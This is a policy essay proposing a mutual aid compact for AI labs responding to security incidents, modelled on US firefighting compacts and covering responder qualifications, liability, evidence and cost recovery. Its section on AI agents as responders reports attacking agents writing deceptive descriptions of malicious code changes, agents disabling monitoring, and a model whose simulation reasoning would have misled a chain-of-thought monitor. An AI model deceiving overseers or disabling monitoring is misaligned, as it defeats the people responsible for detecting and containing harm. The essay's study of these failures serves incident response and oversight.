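A helper with access to several labs is an attractive target for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that it had two near-misses earlier that year.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine, and a flaw in the software disabled the login check. An attacker stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credit over three weeks. METR didn't notice at first because its own tests routinely use models heavily. In May, hackers probed METR's systems and may have wanted access to the most advanced models. Around the same time, METR accidentally left a way into a database containing some sensitive output from private models. It found no sign that anyone had taken this material.

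METR held a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which means an auditor had examined the design of its security controls on a single date. The near-misses show that the certificate guaranteed little about the security of a researcher's personal machine. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal ones.

Fire crews can spread invasive species, so the National Interagency Fire Center's *Interagency Standards for Fire and Fire Aviation Operations* (2026) tells them to clean their vehicles and tools before they arrive at a fire and again before they leave. Helpers in an AI incident could take a similar precaution by working only on the host's computers and taking no files home. This would protect the host from an infected laptop and the helper's employer from anything an intruder had left behind.

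### Four types of AI responder

Fire services already make allowances for experts who don't fit the usual categories. NWCG leaves the minimum qualifications for technical specialists, such as soil scientists, to the agencies that employ them. But soil scientists who work inside the perimeter of an uncontrolled fire must still meet the safety requirements for going there without an escort. An AI compact should also assess helpers' competence separately from whether they can be given access.

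METR has a ready-made scale for access to information. It sorts company data into four levels:

1. published material
2. unpublished results from public models, and keys to those models
3. output from private models, hidden reasoning, and keys to private models or models without safeguards
4. the most sensitive business information, such as training methods and internal incidents

A compact would need to extend this scale to cover access to customers' personal data, which responders may see, and permission to change live systems, which some of them need. The table below is a possible starting point, with an AI agent as the fourth type.

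| Responder | Competence | Access | Test in an exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network investigator | Tracing an intruder and preserving evidence | Copies of activity records and disks; no access to models | Reconstruct a staged intrusion from copied records |
| Containment engineer | Closing flaws, replacing credentials and rebuilding machines | Temporary power to change named systems, with a host engineer approving each change | Stop a staged intruder without destroying evidence |
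| Model investigator | Interpreting agents' records and designing tests of behaviour | Level 3 data and the models involved, on the host's machines; level 4 only as needed | Explain a behaviour that the organisers have planted in a test model |
| AI analysis agent, with a human operator | Searching large volumes of records accurately | Copies of selected records; no internet connection and no power to change anything | Find planted clues, including some that a similar model has tried to explain away |

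NWCG adds a job to its standards only if there is a recurring need for it and industry standards don't already cover it. By the same reasoning, a compact could accept existing cybersecurity certificates for network investigators, along with evidence of practical work. Its members would have to write a new standard for people who investigate AI models.

A model investigator could qualify by completing a task book, which is a list of tasks to carry out in exercises or real incidents, with an evaluator from another organisation signing them off. Serious AI incidents are much rarer than fires, so most tasks would have to allow simulation. The qualification should probably lapse after a year without practice, since a specialist who last examined a model five years ago would have missed several generations of models. NWCG (2026) updates its standards every January, and an AI compact might need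 to do so more often.

The first evaluators would have nobody to certify them. When NWCG creates a new position, it handles this problem by naming people who count as qualified from the start or by setting criteria for choosing them. The investigators and engineers who worked on the incidents of summer 2026 are the obvious candidates.

A lab would certify its own staff, as a fire agency does, but competing labs have more reason to doubt each other's certifications than fire agencies do. The outside evaluator's signature would help show that the staff are competent. To address trust, each lab could review the other members' lists once a year and object to particular people, for instance because they work on a competing product. After accepting someone, a lab could refuse them only if new information came to light.

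Members could later divide each type into grades and match the grades to the severity of the incident. China already has the part of such a scheme that grades incidents. Its emergency guidelines for generative AI services sort them into ten categories and four levels of severity (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

### AI agents as responders

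Responders already depend on AI. The records at OpenAI were often millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). Wijk and colleagues say they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI agents. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records for further incidents and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first stage had flagged.

The agents' work was unreliable. At OpenAI they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often left out the most important findings. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

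The choice of model was a more serious problem. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also running about 5% of the agents in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining. In one case, an attacking agent had written a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators found no specific case of their agents lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

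Anthropic found a related weakness when it tested its newer monitoring systems on its own incidents. A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought would have missed the worst incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was only a simulation. When researchers showed fresh copies of the same model individual pieces of evidence without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. An AI responder should therefore see what an agent did before it sees the agent's explanation. Investigators still need the explanation, but they can add it afterwards and check whether the responder's assessment changes.

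A second model also helps, provided it makes different mistakes. Suppose one model misses 10% of the important episodes. If a second is equally good and its mistakes are unrelated, the two together miss only 1%. If half of each model's misses come from a shared blind spot, together they miss a little over 5%. The second model should therefore come from another developer. It should also run on the host's own machines, or the host would be sending its secrets to a competitor.

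Even then, somebody has to vouch for the AI, and the lab whose model caused the incident can't credibly do so if the AI is closely related to that model. The lab can disclose how the two are related, including any shared training, and an independent tester can measure how many planted clues the AI finds. The test has to be fairly long, because a model that misses one clue in 20 on average still has about a 5% chance of finding all the clues in a 59-clue test.

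Fire services assign each engine a type and give the red card to the person in charge of it. A compact could treat an AI agent the same way, as equipment with measured performance and a qualified human operator. The operator would check a sample of the agent's findings against the original records before signing them, and would be responsible for any mistakes. If there were too much material for a meaningful check, the operator would have to say so in the report, as the investigators at OpenAI did.

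## Who is liable when helpers cause harm or are hurt

A crew from Oregon that goes to a fire in California might burn down a house with a badly placed backfire, lose a firefighter in a road accident, or wreck its engine. The fire compacts have a separate rule for each loss. Damage to the engine is the easiest to deal with, because the state that asked for help normally pays for it. Homeowners and injured firefighters can sue, which makes their losses harder to deal with.

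### Harm to outsiders

Under the northeastern states' 1949 firefighting compact, as approved by the U.S. Congress, neither the helpers nor their state is liable for anything the crew does or fails to do while helping. The requesting state bears "all liability", whichever state's law it arises under. The text makes no exception for recklessness, so if a New Hampshire crew recklessly burned down a barn while helping in Maine, Maine would bear any liability.

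EMAC protects helpers less fully. Article VI treats them as agents of the requesting state if somebody sues, so the law treats an Oregon crew's mistakes in California much like a Californian crew's. The article also shields the crew and Oregon from liability for acts in good faith, but the text that the U.S. Congress approved excludes wilful misconduct, gross negligence and recklessness from good faith.

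The homeowner may still get nothing, because governments have broad immunity for the way they fight fires. In August 2000, US Forest Service crews lit a backfire in Montana's Bitterroot Valley, and more than 100 residents sued, saying it had burned dozens of homes (Claims Journal, 2008). An appeals court ruled that the crews had discretion over how to fight the fire and that the residents couldn't sue them for negligence. More than 160 property owners also lost their case against Arizona over the Yarnell Hill fire. According to Courthouse News, the court thought ruling for them would turn the state into an insurer of private property.

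Gross negligence is hard to prove. Fire Law Blog describes a Maryland case in which a family said an ambulance crew arrived slowly, was "lackadaisical" and gave a patient the wrong drug. The court concluded that the family was taking facts out of context to get around the crew's immunity.

### Harm to helpers

Both compacts make each state compensate its own injured people on the same terms as if they had been hurt at home. An Oregon firefighter who breaks her leg in California claims from Oregon's workers' compensation scheme, which pays regardless of fault. Under EMAC, Oregon can't use the ordinary repayment clause to pass that cost on to California.

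An injured firefighter may also want to sue another agency at the fire. In Justia's summary of *Quigley v. Garden Valley*, a water truck ran over firefighter Rebecca Quigley as she slept at a fire camp. She sued two fire districts and three of their employees, and California's Court of Appeal held that they were immune. The state's Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2019, ruling that a public body can lose this immunity if it raises the defence too late.

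AI responders mostly work at desks, so injuries should be rare, and a compact can require each lab to keep insuring the staff it lends. Independent researchers may have no employer to insure them. According to ASTHO, the association of state health officials, the federal government covers volunteers in its disaster medical system under the scheme for its own injured employees. A public reserve of AI responders could use the same scheme.

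The assisting lab is more likely to be hurt than its engineers. An engineer could bring malicious software back to the lab, or an intruder could steal the tools she took with her. The closest firefighting equivalent is a wrecked fire engine, but a fire engine has a known price, and a stolen model might be worth more than the company that asked for help. No sensible host would promise to pay for that without a limit. It would be better to keep anything that valuable off the host's network.

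### Who the clauses leave out

EMAC's immunity covers "officers or employees" of a state, so it doesn't cover city firefighters, volunteers, contractors or company staff unless a state brings them in. ASTHO's *Emergency Management Assistance Compact Fact Sheet* (2012) notes that even local governments aren't parties to the compact. EMAC's *Agent of the State* warns that people who don't work for a state government are "at risk" without a formal designation or agreement.

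The northeastern compact avoided part of this problem by counting volunteers as employees if they legally belonged to a state's forest fire force. Under EMAC, each state has had to find its own solution. The Maine Legislature's *Right to call for and employ assistance* gives people called up by the state's emergency agencies the same immunity as state employees and, with some exceptions, the same workers' compensation, including when they go to another state. According to the Maryland Department of Health's *Volunteer Protections*, Maryland gives its medical reserve volunteers similar protection from lawsuits once they have registered and the state has activated them.

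Lopez, Kershner and Penn explain in *EMAC Volunteers* that Indiana does this for members of its mobile support units, who may be retired, self-employed or working for a company. But if a member is hurt, Indiana may pay only for medical treatment or burial.

A state could cover a lab's engineers with a law like Indiana's. But EMAC applies only to help between states, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. If one sent engineers to the other, California would need to protect them under its own law.

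Protecting the engineer doesn't necessarily protect her employer. Maryland's highest court considered this in a case involving a paramedic from TransCare, a commercial ambulance company. In November 2007 a hospital nurse invited him to ride along on another company's helicopter for training. During the flight a child's breathing tube slipped, the crew couldn't find the right mask, and the child, according to his family, suffered severe brain damage. The family sued TransCare but not the paramedic, and TransCare argued that two immunity laws protected it. In *TransCare Maryland, Inc. et al. v. Bryson Murray, et al*, McDonald (2013) wrote for the court that neither law necessarily protected the company, and that the state's Good Samaritan law did not cover a commercial ambulance company even if its employee was immune.

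The court didn't decide whether the paramedic had been negligent, but the ruling should still worry a lab that lends staff, because his position was much like a borrowed engineer's. He was working alongside another organisation's team when an emergency arose, and the injured party sued his employer.

New Jersey's Supreme Court reached a different result in June 2026. Paramedics had needed three attempts to insert a breathing tube in an infant, who suffered a brain injury. Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Immunity for Paramedics in Infant's Brain Injury* (2026) reports that the court upheld their immunity under a state law that protects emergency care given in good faith. The difference seems to come more from the statutes than from what the crews did.

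Under Maryland's Good Samaritan law, a company and its fire brigade can both be immune from claims of ordinary negligence when the brigade answers a call outside the company's premises, provided they don't charge and the brigade members have the required training. Legislators could extend the same protection to a lab that lends its security team. Maine has considered an emergency compact bill with broader wording, which would plainly include companies. It would make "any person or entity" giving aid an agent of the jurisdiction that asked for it.

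### Why companies can't write the same clause

A state can limit claims in its own courts, but it can't by itself shield its crews from claims in another state's courts. As Lopez and colleagues point out, Article VI works because every state that might receive help has enacted it. If one state's law were enough, somebody injured in California could lose the right to sue there because of a law passed only in Oregon.

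Even among states, the protection has gaps. Wyoming Statutes' *Liability* (2026) replaces EMAC's good-faith immunity with a rule that helpers in Wyoming are liable under the state's Governmental Claims Act, the law on suing its public bodies. So an Oregon crew can't assume it has the same protection in Wyoming as in California.

The regional forest fire compacts have had more serious trouble. Alaska's state forester, Chris Maisch, told a Senate committee that some states couldn't send crews or aircraft to members of other compacts because the law didn't protect them from liability. The southern compacts were reluctant to accept help from the northeastern and northwestern ones, and the northwestern compact neither sent help to other compacts nor accepted it from them. The National Association of State Foresters said the problem affected half the states, even in extreme emergencies. The association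 was lobbying to change the law, and states could still use EMAC once a governor had declared an emergency. But the dispute shows that a missing liability clause can keep willing agencies from helping.

The Great Plains compact, as the Kansas Legislature enacted it, partly answers the liability question by extending its mutual aid terms to states in other regional compacts if their legislatures agree. Companies have no legislature to do this for them, but they can give up claims against each other, promise to cover each other's losses, or buy insurance.

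The Reciprocal Fire Protection Act of 1955 lets federal agencies that protect government property make agreements with nearby fire organisations, including private companies. The U.S. Code's *Reciprocal Fire Protection Agreements* requires every such agreement to waive all claims between the parties for loss, damage, injury or death that results from carrying it out. If a factory's fire engine backs into an air force hangar while helping under such an agreement, the air force can't claim for the damage. A motorist hit by the engine can still sue, because she never agreed to the waiver.

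A waiver is fairest when the parties help each other about equally often. Suppose each deployment of borrowed engineers has a 1% chance of causing $50 million of damage to the host, an expected loss of $500,000. If two labs each help the other five times, each has an expected loss of $2.5 million that it can't claim for. If a large lab helps a small one nine times and receives help once, the small lab's expected loss is $4.5 million and the large lab's is $500,000. The small lab might still accept the waiver, since the help could easily be worth more than $4.5 million, but it would have reason to ask for insurance.

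An indemnity protects helpers from outsiders' lawsuits only if the company that gave it can pay, and a lab in a serious incident may soon face many claims at once. Insurance is more dependable, though policies have limits and may exclude work on another company's systems. A compact should require proof of cover before an incident so that there is time to check the exclusions.

### The wrong system at a hospital

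Suppose an intruder has broken into a lab's network, and a rival lab lends an engineer to help. She means to shut down a compromised group of servers but mistypes the name and shuts down a different group. Those servers run a tool that a hospital uses to flag urgent brain scans. Without it, staff take two hours to notice a patient's stroke, and the patient suffers permanent damage, for which compensation would be $10 million.

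Mistyping a name is probably ordinary negligence. If the host had warned her that a hospital depended on those servers and she had carried on without checking, a court might call that recklessness, and EMAC's protection would not apply.

Suppose a state had requested the engineer's help through EMAC, and her home state had made her a temporary employee. She and her home state would be immune, and the patient could sue the requesting state as far as that state's law allowed. The rival lab, her employer, would be less protected, because Article VI names states and their staff but not private employers. As in the TransCare case, the patient's lawyers could argue that her immunity didn't extend to the lab. The host could also be liable for its own mistakes, such as giving two groups of servers confusingly similar names.

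If the labs had only a contract, the patient could sue the engineer and both companies. The rival might argue that the host was her temporary employer because it was directing her work, but a court might not agree. Suppose the patient wins the full $10 million from the rival. The host has promised to cover up to $6 million, and the rival's insurer pays $3 million, leaving the rival to pay $1 million plus any legal costs that neither covers. If the host is bankrupt, the rival pays $7 million. The hospital's contract with the host might limit what the hospital can claim, but the patient didn't sign that contract either.

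A statute could protect the engineer and her employer while still letting the patient sue someone else. The host is the most natural choice, because it asked for the help and chose the task. A public fund could pay if the host couldn't.

| Arrangement | Whom the patient can sue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EMAC, with the engineer as a state employee | The requesting state, within limits; the host for its own mistakes; perhaps the rival lab | The state may be immune, and the rival's position is unclear |
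| Contract between labs | The engineer and both labs | The rival depends on the host's money and on insurance |
| Possible statute | The host, or a public fund if the host can't pay | Legislators have to pass it and finance the fund |

The statute would have to specify whether it shifts liability or abolishes it. A model law for volunteer health workers, which Lopez and colleagues describe, offers states both options. In one version, the volunteer is immune and nobody else is liable in the volunteer's place. In the other, the state must defend the volunteer and pay the claim. An AI statute should follow the second version, because the patient had no say in who ran commands on the lab's servers.

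That version protects only volunteers who receive no more than $500, not counting any salary their employer keeps paying them. An AI law would need a similar exception, since labs would normally keep paying the engineers they lend.

### Causing an incident and helping with one

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is about who caused an incident. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed it in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, after investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. In the suit, he calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably endangers or interferes with the public. He wants a judge to order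 the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. It also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

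A court could accept all of these accusations without deciding anything about the people who helped afterwards. EMAC's immunity is similarly limited to what helpers do while giving aid, so it wouldn't protect a state that had started the fire.

Governments can be liable for letting an emergency develop, even though they have wide immunity for how they respond to one. According to Police1, a law enforcement news site, a federal judge found the US government liable for negligence and public nuisance over the 2016–17 protest camps near an oil pipeline in North Dakota, and determined that it owed the state about $27.8 million. An AI compact should keep this distinction so that a lab cannot cause an incident, join the response and claim immunity for both.

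The distinction is hardest to apply when the lab that caused the incident also sends help. If OpenAI had sent engineers to repair Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 and some data had then disappeared, the companies might never have agreed on whether OpenAI's agents or its engineers had destroyed it. A compact could protect the individual engineers but not their employer. OpenAI would have had little to gain from arguing over the cause, since it could be liable either way. This might make a lab slower to offer repairs, but the lab would already have a strong reason to limit the damage its agents had caused.

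### Whether immunity makes helpers careless

People who don't have to pay for their mistakes may be less careful. The usual reply is that people who fear a lawsuit won't help at all. The common law (law developed through judges' decisions) gives them a reason to stay away, because it generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger but requires anyone who starts to help to take reasonable care. McDonald writes that this discouraged skilled people from giving emergency aid "in theory, at least". Starting in 1959, every American state passed a law to reassure them.

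West Virginia's guide for emergency planners, Ready WV's *Utilizing Volunteers in Emergency Response*, also treats fear of liability as a possible barrier to volunteering. This is plausible, but the guide doesn't show how many people decline to volunteer for that reason. Stronger evidence comes from the regional fire compacts, where a gap in the law led agencies to hold back spare crews and aircraft.

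A lab's lawyers would probably be at least as cautious as a state forester. If an engineer on loan has a 1% chance of causing $50 million of damage, lending that engineer without legal protection has an expected cost of $500,000. The assisting lab might get little in return and might be helping a competitor. Many labs would refuse or send someone with orders not to touch anything.

Making the host liable also weakens care less than the objection suggests. Suppose having a second engineer check every shutdown command halves the chance of a disastrous mistake to 0.5%, saving an expected $250,000 per deployment. If the host has to pay for mistakes, it has good reason to insist on the check, and it can do so because it has operational control.

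This reasoning is weaker for specialists whose work the host doesn't understand. The host might not know which checks to ask for, and a lab that is immune from liability could keep its best people and lend its weakest. One remedy is to leave the assisting lab liable for the first $250,000 of any damage its staff cause through ordinary negligence. At a 1% risk of paying the full amount, the expected cost is $2,500 per deployment, which is too small to deter help but enough to make a manager consider whom to send. An engineer who makes an honest mistake should pay nothing, though she could still lose her certification.

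The exclusion for gross negligence should stay, but it needs examples from AI work. Deleting the only copy of the evidence without asking should probably count, while choosing the wrong server under pressure probably shouldn't. Without such examples, an engineer working on an unfamiliar network would have to guess what counts as gross negligence.

### Evidence and legal privilege

Helpers who are immune from liability can still be called to give evidence. Police officers who deploy through EMAC may have to testify after they return home, according to EMAC's *Tips for Law Enforcement Deployments*. The guidance suggests pairing visiting teams with local officers, who can make the arrests and appear in court later. An AI compact could likewise have one of the host's engineers work beside each helper, copy the evidence and sign the record. Courts would then need to call helpers less often.

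Lawyers for an injured customer could seek a borrowed engineer's notes, messages and laptop. If she had used her employer's tools, the lawyers might ask about those too, and her employer could have to disclose secrets in a lawsuit over someone else's incident. Using only the host's computers would reduce this risk. The host should also agree in advance to pay for the helper's lawyer and to ask the court to keep her employer's secrets confidential.

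Legal privilege gives less protection than companies may expect. It covers confidential communications with lawyers to get legal advice, and a related rule protects documents written because of an expected lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts from disclosure. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had directed the work. The bank already had a contract with the firm for similar services and had shared the report with regulators and dozens of employees.

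Mutual aid makes legal privilege harder to preserve, because a host that shows its lawyers' advice to a rival's engineers may lose the right to keep that advice secret. But if every technical finding goes through the lawyers first, the engineers can't work quickly. The safest arrangement is for responders to share a plain record of what they saw and did, written on the assumption that a court might read it, while the lawyers keep their advice in separate documents that aren't shared.

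Legislators could go further and stop plaintiffs from using the responders' shared record in lawsuits. That would encourage candour, but it could leave the hospital's patient unable to prove what happened. A narrower rule would protect the helpers' opinions about what went wrong but still allow the activity logs, commands and times as evidence.

California's complaint shows why companies want such protection. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that its agents had disabled monitoring, and research the company published about how hard capable models are to supervise. A lab's lawyers could conclude that it should publish less. But Boone reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency that hides the full extent of its violations, so publishing less would also carry legal risk.

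## Who pays, and how costs are recovered

A borrowed fire crew costs money even when nothing goes wrong, because it uses fuel, earns overtime and leaves shifts at home for colleagues to cover. American agreements handle these costs in three main ways. The help may be free, free only while the danger lasts, or paid for in full.

### Three payment rules

Under the State of California's *California Disaster and Civil Defense Master Mutual Aid Agreement*, cities, counties and state agencies help one another without charge unless they have agreed otherwise. This avoids invoicing but burdens departments that give more help than they receive. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1283* (2025) proposed paying departments for what they spend on mutual aid missions, including overtime and cover for shifts at home, which suggests that free help had become a strain.

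Under the *Cal OES / CAL FIRE Mutual Aid Letter 2026*, a local fire chief can call on state crews without charge, even before anyone has declared a local emergency, for as long as they are needed to prevent an "imminent threat to life and property". After that, the chief should send the crews home or start paying for them, an arrangement the letter calls assistance-by-hire. The letter also forbids using mutual aid to shift the cost of an emergency to somebody else.

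This rule gives the chief a financial incentive to say the danger isn't over. At a fire, other people can at least see whether it is still burning. After an intrusion, nobody can be sure that the intruder hasn't left a way back in, so a lab could plausibly claim to be in an emergency for months. An AI compact should therefore end any free period after a fixed time, such as 48 hours.

EMAC's *Guide to Eligible Expenses and Source Documentation* (2023) explains that, under Article IX of the compact, the requesting state owes the assisting state its costs from the start, except compensation for injured workers. The assisting state can waive all or part of the bill.

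When local crews in California help the state fire agency or a federal one, the agency that receives the help pays for it at standard rates under a separate contract, the California Fire Assistance Agreement. A small town may therefore send an engine to a neighboring town without charge one week and be paid for sending it to a national forest the week after. Cal OES's *Third Addendum to Agreement for Local Government Fire and Emergency Assistance* extended the contract to 30 October 2026, and it is unclear whether the parties have renewed it since.

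### From estimate to invoice

An EMAC bill can start before an emergency, when a fire department describes a team and estimates its cost in a "mission ready package". The department uploads the package to a shared system, and the cost estimate later goes into the agreement that both states sign for the mission.

The National Emergency Management Association's *EMAC FAQs for Auditors, Finance and Budget Officers, and Contractors* (2024) lists the costs that states can claim: staff, travel, equipment, supplies and anything else the two states negotiate. Costs must be reasonable and related to the mission. EMAC tells crews to keep timesheets, receipts, mileage logs and invoices as they work, because reconstructing them weeks later is slow. The crew's department sends one signed claim per mission to its own state, which bills the state that received the help.

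The association recommends that each step take no more than 45 days. If a claim goes from a fire district to Oregon and then to California, and the money comes back the same way, the four steps take up to 180 days when everyone is on time. A state that misses a deadline can still claim. If the two states disagree, their EMAC coordinators try to settle it, then their emergency directors, and finally their governors.

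The California contract avoids many arguments by fixing prices in advance. Cal OES's *Updated 2026 Rate Letter* (2026) sets $173.09 an hour for a Type 3 engine, for up to 16 hours in any 24, or at most about $2,769 a day before the crew's wages. It allows $151 a night for lodging and $78 a day for meals and incidentals, and adds 15% for administration unless a department has filed its own rate. Every department must file its pay rates each year, and its representative certifies them under penalty of perjury. Cal OES checks a sample of departments annually and gives them 30 days to produce their documents.

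Standard rates cause trouble when they are wrong. In July 2025 FEMA, the federal emergency agency, cut its national rate for a Type 3 engine from $156.74 to $90.66 an hour, and California's rates fell too in November. Hoodline's *FEMA Slashes Wildfire Cash, California Chiefs Warn Engines May Stay Home* (2026) reports that small volunteer districts expected to struggle to pay for fuel and repairs. Cal OES and FEMA then worked out California-specific rates about 10% above the level before the cut.

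AI labs have an extra reason to use standard prices, because an itemised bill would reveal to a competitor what a lab pays its engineers and its cloud provider. An independent auditor could check the hours worked without disclosing salaries to anyone. Chip prices change faster than the cost of running a fire engine, so the compact should probably update its chip prices monthly.

### Federal grants are a separate matter

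A state that receives help may recover some of its costs from FEMA. Federal fire management grants cover 75% of eligible costs, according to Cal OES's *Administration/Reimbursement*, and the state pays the other 25%. A state can ask for a grant while the fire is still out of control, and FEMA decides within hours whether the fire qualifies. FEMA pays later, and only if the costs pass a threshold.

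A state owes its helpers the same amount regardless of how much FEMA reimburses. Suppose Oregon bills California $1 million and FEMA accepts $800,000 of it as eligible. If FEMA pays California $600,000, California must cover the other $400,000. If FEMA rejects the whole claim, California still owes Oregon $1 million. The National Emergency Management Association tells states not to wait for federal money before they pay.

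The federal rules are themselves a burden. GAO's *Wildfires* (2024), a review by Congress's auditors, covers interviews with 22 governments that had received federal help after fires. Officials in five of seven states, six of 11 counties and two of four tribes complained that the fire grants took too much administrative work. One county's firefighters were all volunteers and couldn't help with the paperwork while fighting the fire. The auditors did not choose a representative sample, so these proportions may not hold nationally.

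EMAC claims have become easier. Since September 2022, FEMA has not separately examined whether the costs of an EMAC mission are reasonable, provided the states followed EMAC's own rules. It commits the money based on the signed mission agreement and closes the file once it has the claim forms and proof of payment. Members of an AI compact who want government money could aim for the same treatment, with the government approving the price list once instead of disputing each invoice.

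### Why payment is late

Some of the worst delays happen because the party owed the money doesn't bill for it on time. Nevada's forestry division failed to bill for roughly $32.7 million of firefighting in other states between 2020 and 2024. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada forestry division recovers millions in out-of-state firefighting costs* attributes this largely to staff turnover and a new billing system, adopted in 2023, that couldn't issue invoices until October 2024. The division later recovered more than two-thirds of the money.

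Other delays come from disputes about which costs must be reimbursed. In July 2017 California said the US Forest Service owed it $18 million for the previous year's fires and threatened to stop responding in national forests. The Los Angeles Times' *Fiery rhetoric from California to the feds over $18 million debt* (2017) explains that the Forest Service had begun to read a 1955 law as forbidding payment for volunteers, who made up a third of the state's firefighters. The Forest Service replied that it had paid about $14 million by the end of June. According to Claims Journal's *Feds Say Most of $18M Owed for California Firefighting Has Been Repaid* (2017), the rest included administrative costs that it might not have to cover. California's current rate letter addresses both issues by setting a standard wage for departments with no pay rates on file and a standard 15% for administrative costs.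 Agreed rates don't prevent every dispute, however. KQED's *Fire Officials* describes one over $9.2 million, in which the state's fire chief objected to new federal paperwork.

Repayment can be slow. In Inside Climate News' *Wildfires Are Burning State Budgets*, New Mexico's state forester says federal agencies take up to 24 months to repay the state and use states "like a bank". Local fire chiefs have waited more than a year for repayment, according to *Harder's Bill Funding Local Fire Departments Passes House*, from the Office of Rep. Josh Harder. The 2025 version of Harder's bill would only urge agencies to pay within a year, and Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, lists it as still in committee. States can also be slow to pay federal agencies.

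FEMA has delayed larger sums. *FEMA delays $11 billion in state disaster reimbursements*, by Mattson and Freel, reports that the agency pushed payments to 45 states into the 2026 fiscal year. In NPR's *Communities are waiting on billions in disaster funding from the Trump administration* (2026), emergency managers from several states describe a backlog that strains local budgets. The backlog coincided with a June 2025 decision to review grants above a certain size more closely.

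The California State Auditor (2012) found that the state's emergency agency generally processed local claims within the required time. The finding is old, but it suggests that a single office with standard forms can pay promptly when it has the money.

Waiting two years for an $800,000 repayment would cost a large lab less than $100,000 at 6% interest, which it would hardly notice, but the same delay might leave a small nonprofit evaluator unable to pay its staff. An AI compact should therefore pay independent helpers first, perhaps with half of their estimated costs in advance.

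### When somebody started the fire

California law makes a person who negligently starts a fire, or lets one escape, liable for the cost of fighting it. An agency that fought the fire can collect its costs as a debt. To do so, it needs good records of what it spent, and investigators have to find where the fire began and show who was negligent. Even then, the person liable, such as a camper who left a fire burning, may be unable to pay.

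Electric utilities do have money, so how much they should pay is a political question. Governor Newsom proposed easing their wildfire costs in 2026 but dropped the plan in August. *After weeks of pushback, Newsom drops his utility wildfire cost plan* (Kuang and Sumagaysay, 2026) reports that lawmakers refused to shift the burden to insurers and survivors. A severe AI incident could easily lead to a similar dispute over who should bear a loss too large for anyone to bear comfortably.

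No comparable law covers the cost of responding to an AI incident. American courts often refuse to let a government recover the cost of emergency services from whoever caused the emergency, unless a statute allows it. A company that helped voluntarily could also find it hard to recover its costs from a lab it had no contract with.

Members of a compact could solve this by each promising to repay the cost of responding to any incident that their own models caused, whether or not they had been negligent. Investigators would then only need to show whose model caused the incident, which took about a week in July 2026 and would usually be much easier than proving negligence. If a supplier's faulty software had contributed, the lab could pay first and then seek repayment from the supplier.

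### A bill for engineers and chips

Suppose a lab asks a rival for 12 engineers for six days and 2,000 AI chips for 96 hours. The bill is

staff hours × loaded wage + chip-hours × price per chip-hour + travel + losses

The loaded wage is what an hour of an engineer's time costs the employer, including benefits and overheads. If it is $300 and everyone works ten hours a day, staff cost 720 hours × $300 = $216,000.

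If a chip also rents for $3 an hour, the rental cost is 192,000 chip-hours × $3 = $576,000. Rental prices depend on the chip and the length of the contract, and each extra dollar per hour adds $192,000 to the bill.

At California's rates, lodging and meals for 12 engineers for six days cost $229 × 72 = $16,488. Fares of $500 each bring travel costs to $22,488, all of which the engineers could avoid by working remotely. If nothing is lost or damaged, the total including travel is $814,488.

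| Rule | Requesting lab pays | Assisting lab bears |
|---|---|---|
| Free by default | $0 | $814,488 |
| Free for the first 48 hours | $446,992 | $367,496 |
| Full reimbursement, as under EMAC | $814,488 | $0 |

The second row includes charges for four of the six days of work and travel and for half the chip-hours, assuming the chips were lent from the first day.

Copying California's fire rates word for word would misprice chips in two ways. The 16-hour limit would cut the charge for them to $384,000, although chips can run 24 hours a day. The 15% for administration would then add $57,600, although chips involve hardly any paperwork. The final bill would be $715,861, which looks reasonable only because the two errors partly cancel out.

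The lender's real cost is also hardest to estimate for the chips. If they were idle, lending them costs little more than electricity. In that case, at 15 cents per chip-hour, the chips cost the lender $28,800 and the whole mission costs it $267,288.

Suppose instead that the chips came from a training run that was using 10,000 of them. If the run can continue on the other 8,000 but loses four hours while engineers rearrange it, the lender wastes another 40,000 chip-hours, worth $120,000, and its cost rises to $934,488. If the run has to stop altogether, the other 8,000 chips sit unused for 96 hours. That adds $2,304,000 and brings the total to $3,118,488, almost 12 times the cost of lending idle chips.

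A promise to repay "costs" would leave the two labs arguing over this range after the incident. The compact should set one price per chip-hour and require lenders to offer idle chips first. If a lender has to interrupt a training run, it should state the restart cost in its offer so that the requesting lab can look elsewhere. Lenders should not bill for revenue lost to a delayed product, because nobody can check the amount and it could exceed all other costs combined. A lender that finds these terms too harsh can refuse to lend. Setting a price does not solve the technical problem of getting the chips to the requesting lab's engineers safely.

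By comparison, five Type 3 engines for six days would cost about $83,000 at California's rates, excluding crews. A fire department can absorb that now and then to keep good relations. Few companies would repeatedly give a competitor $800,000 of help, so free help is a poor default for AI incidents, at least when it includes computing power.

### Who should bear the cost

If the requesting lab caused the incident, it should pay for all the help it receives, with no free period. A lab that could use its rivals' engineers for nothing would have less reason to test its models carefully. A bill of $814,488 is unlikely to do much to delay a request for help from a company that spends billions of dollars a year. The embarrassment of asking and the risk of lawsuits are likely to matter more.

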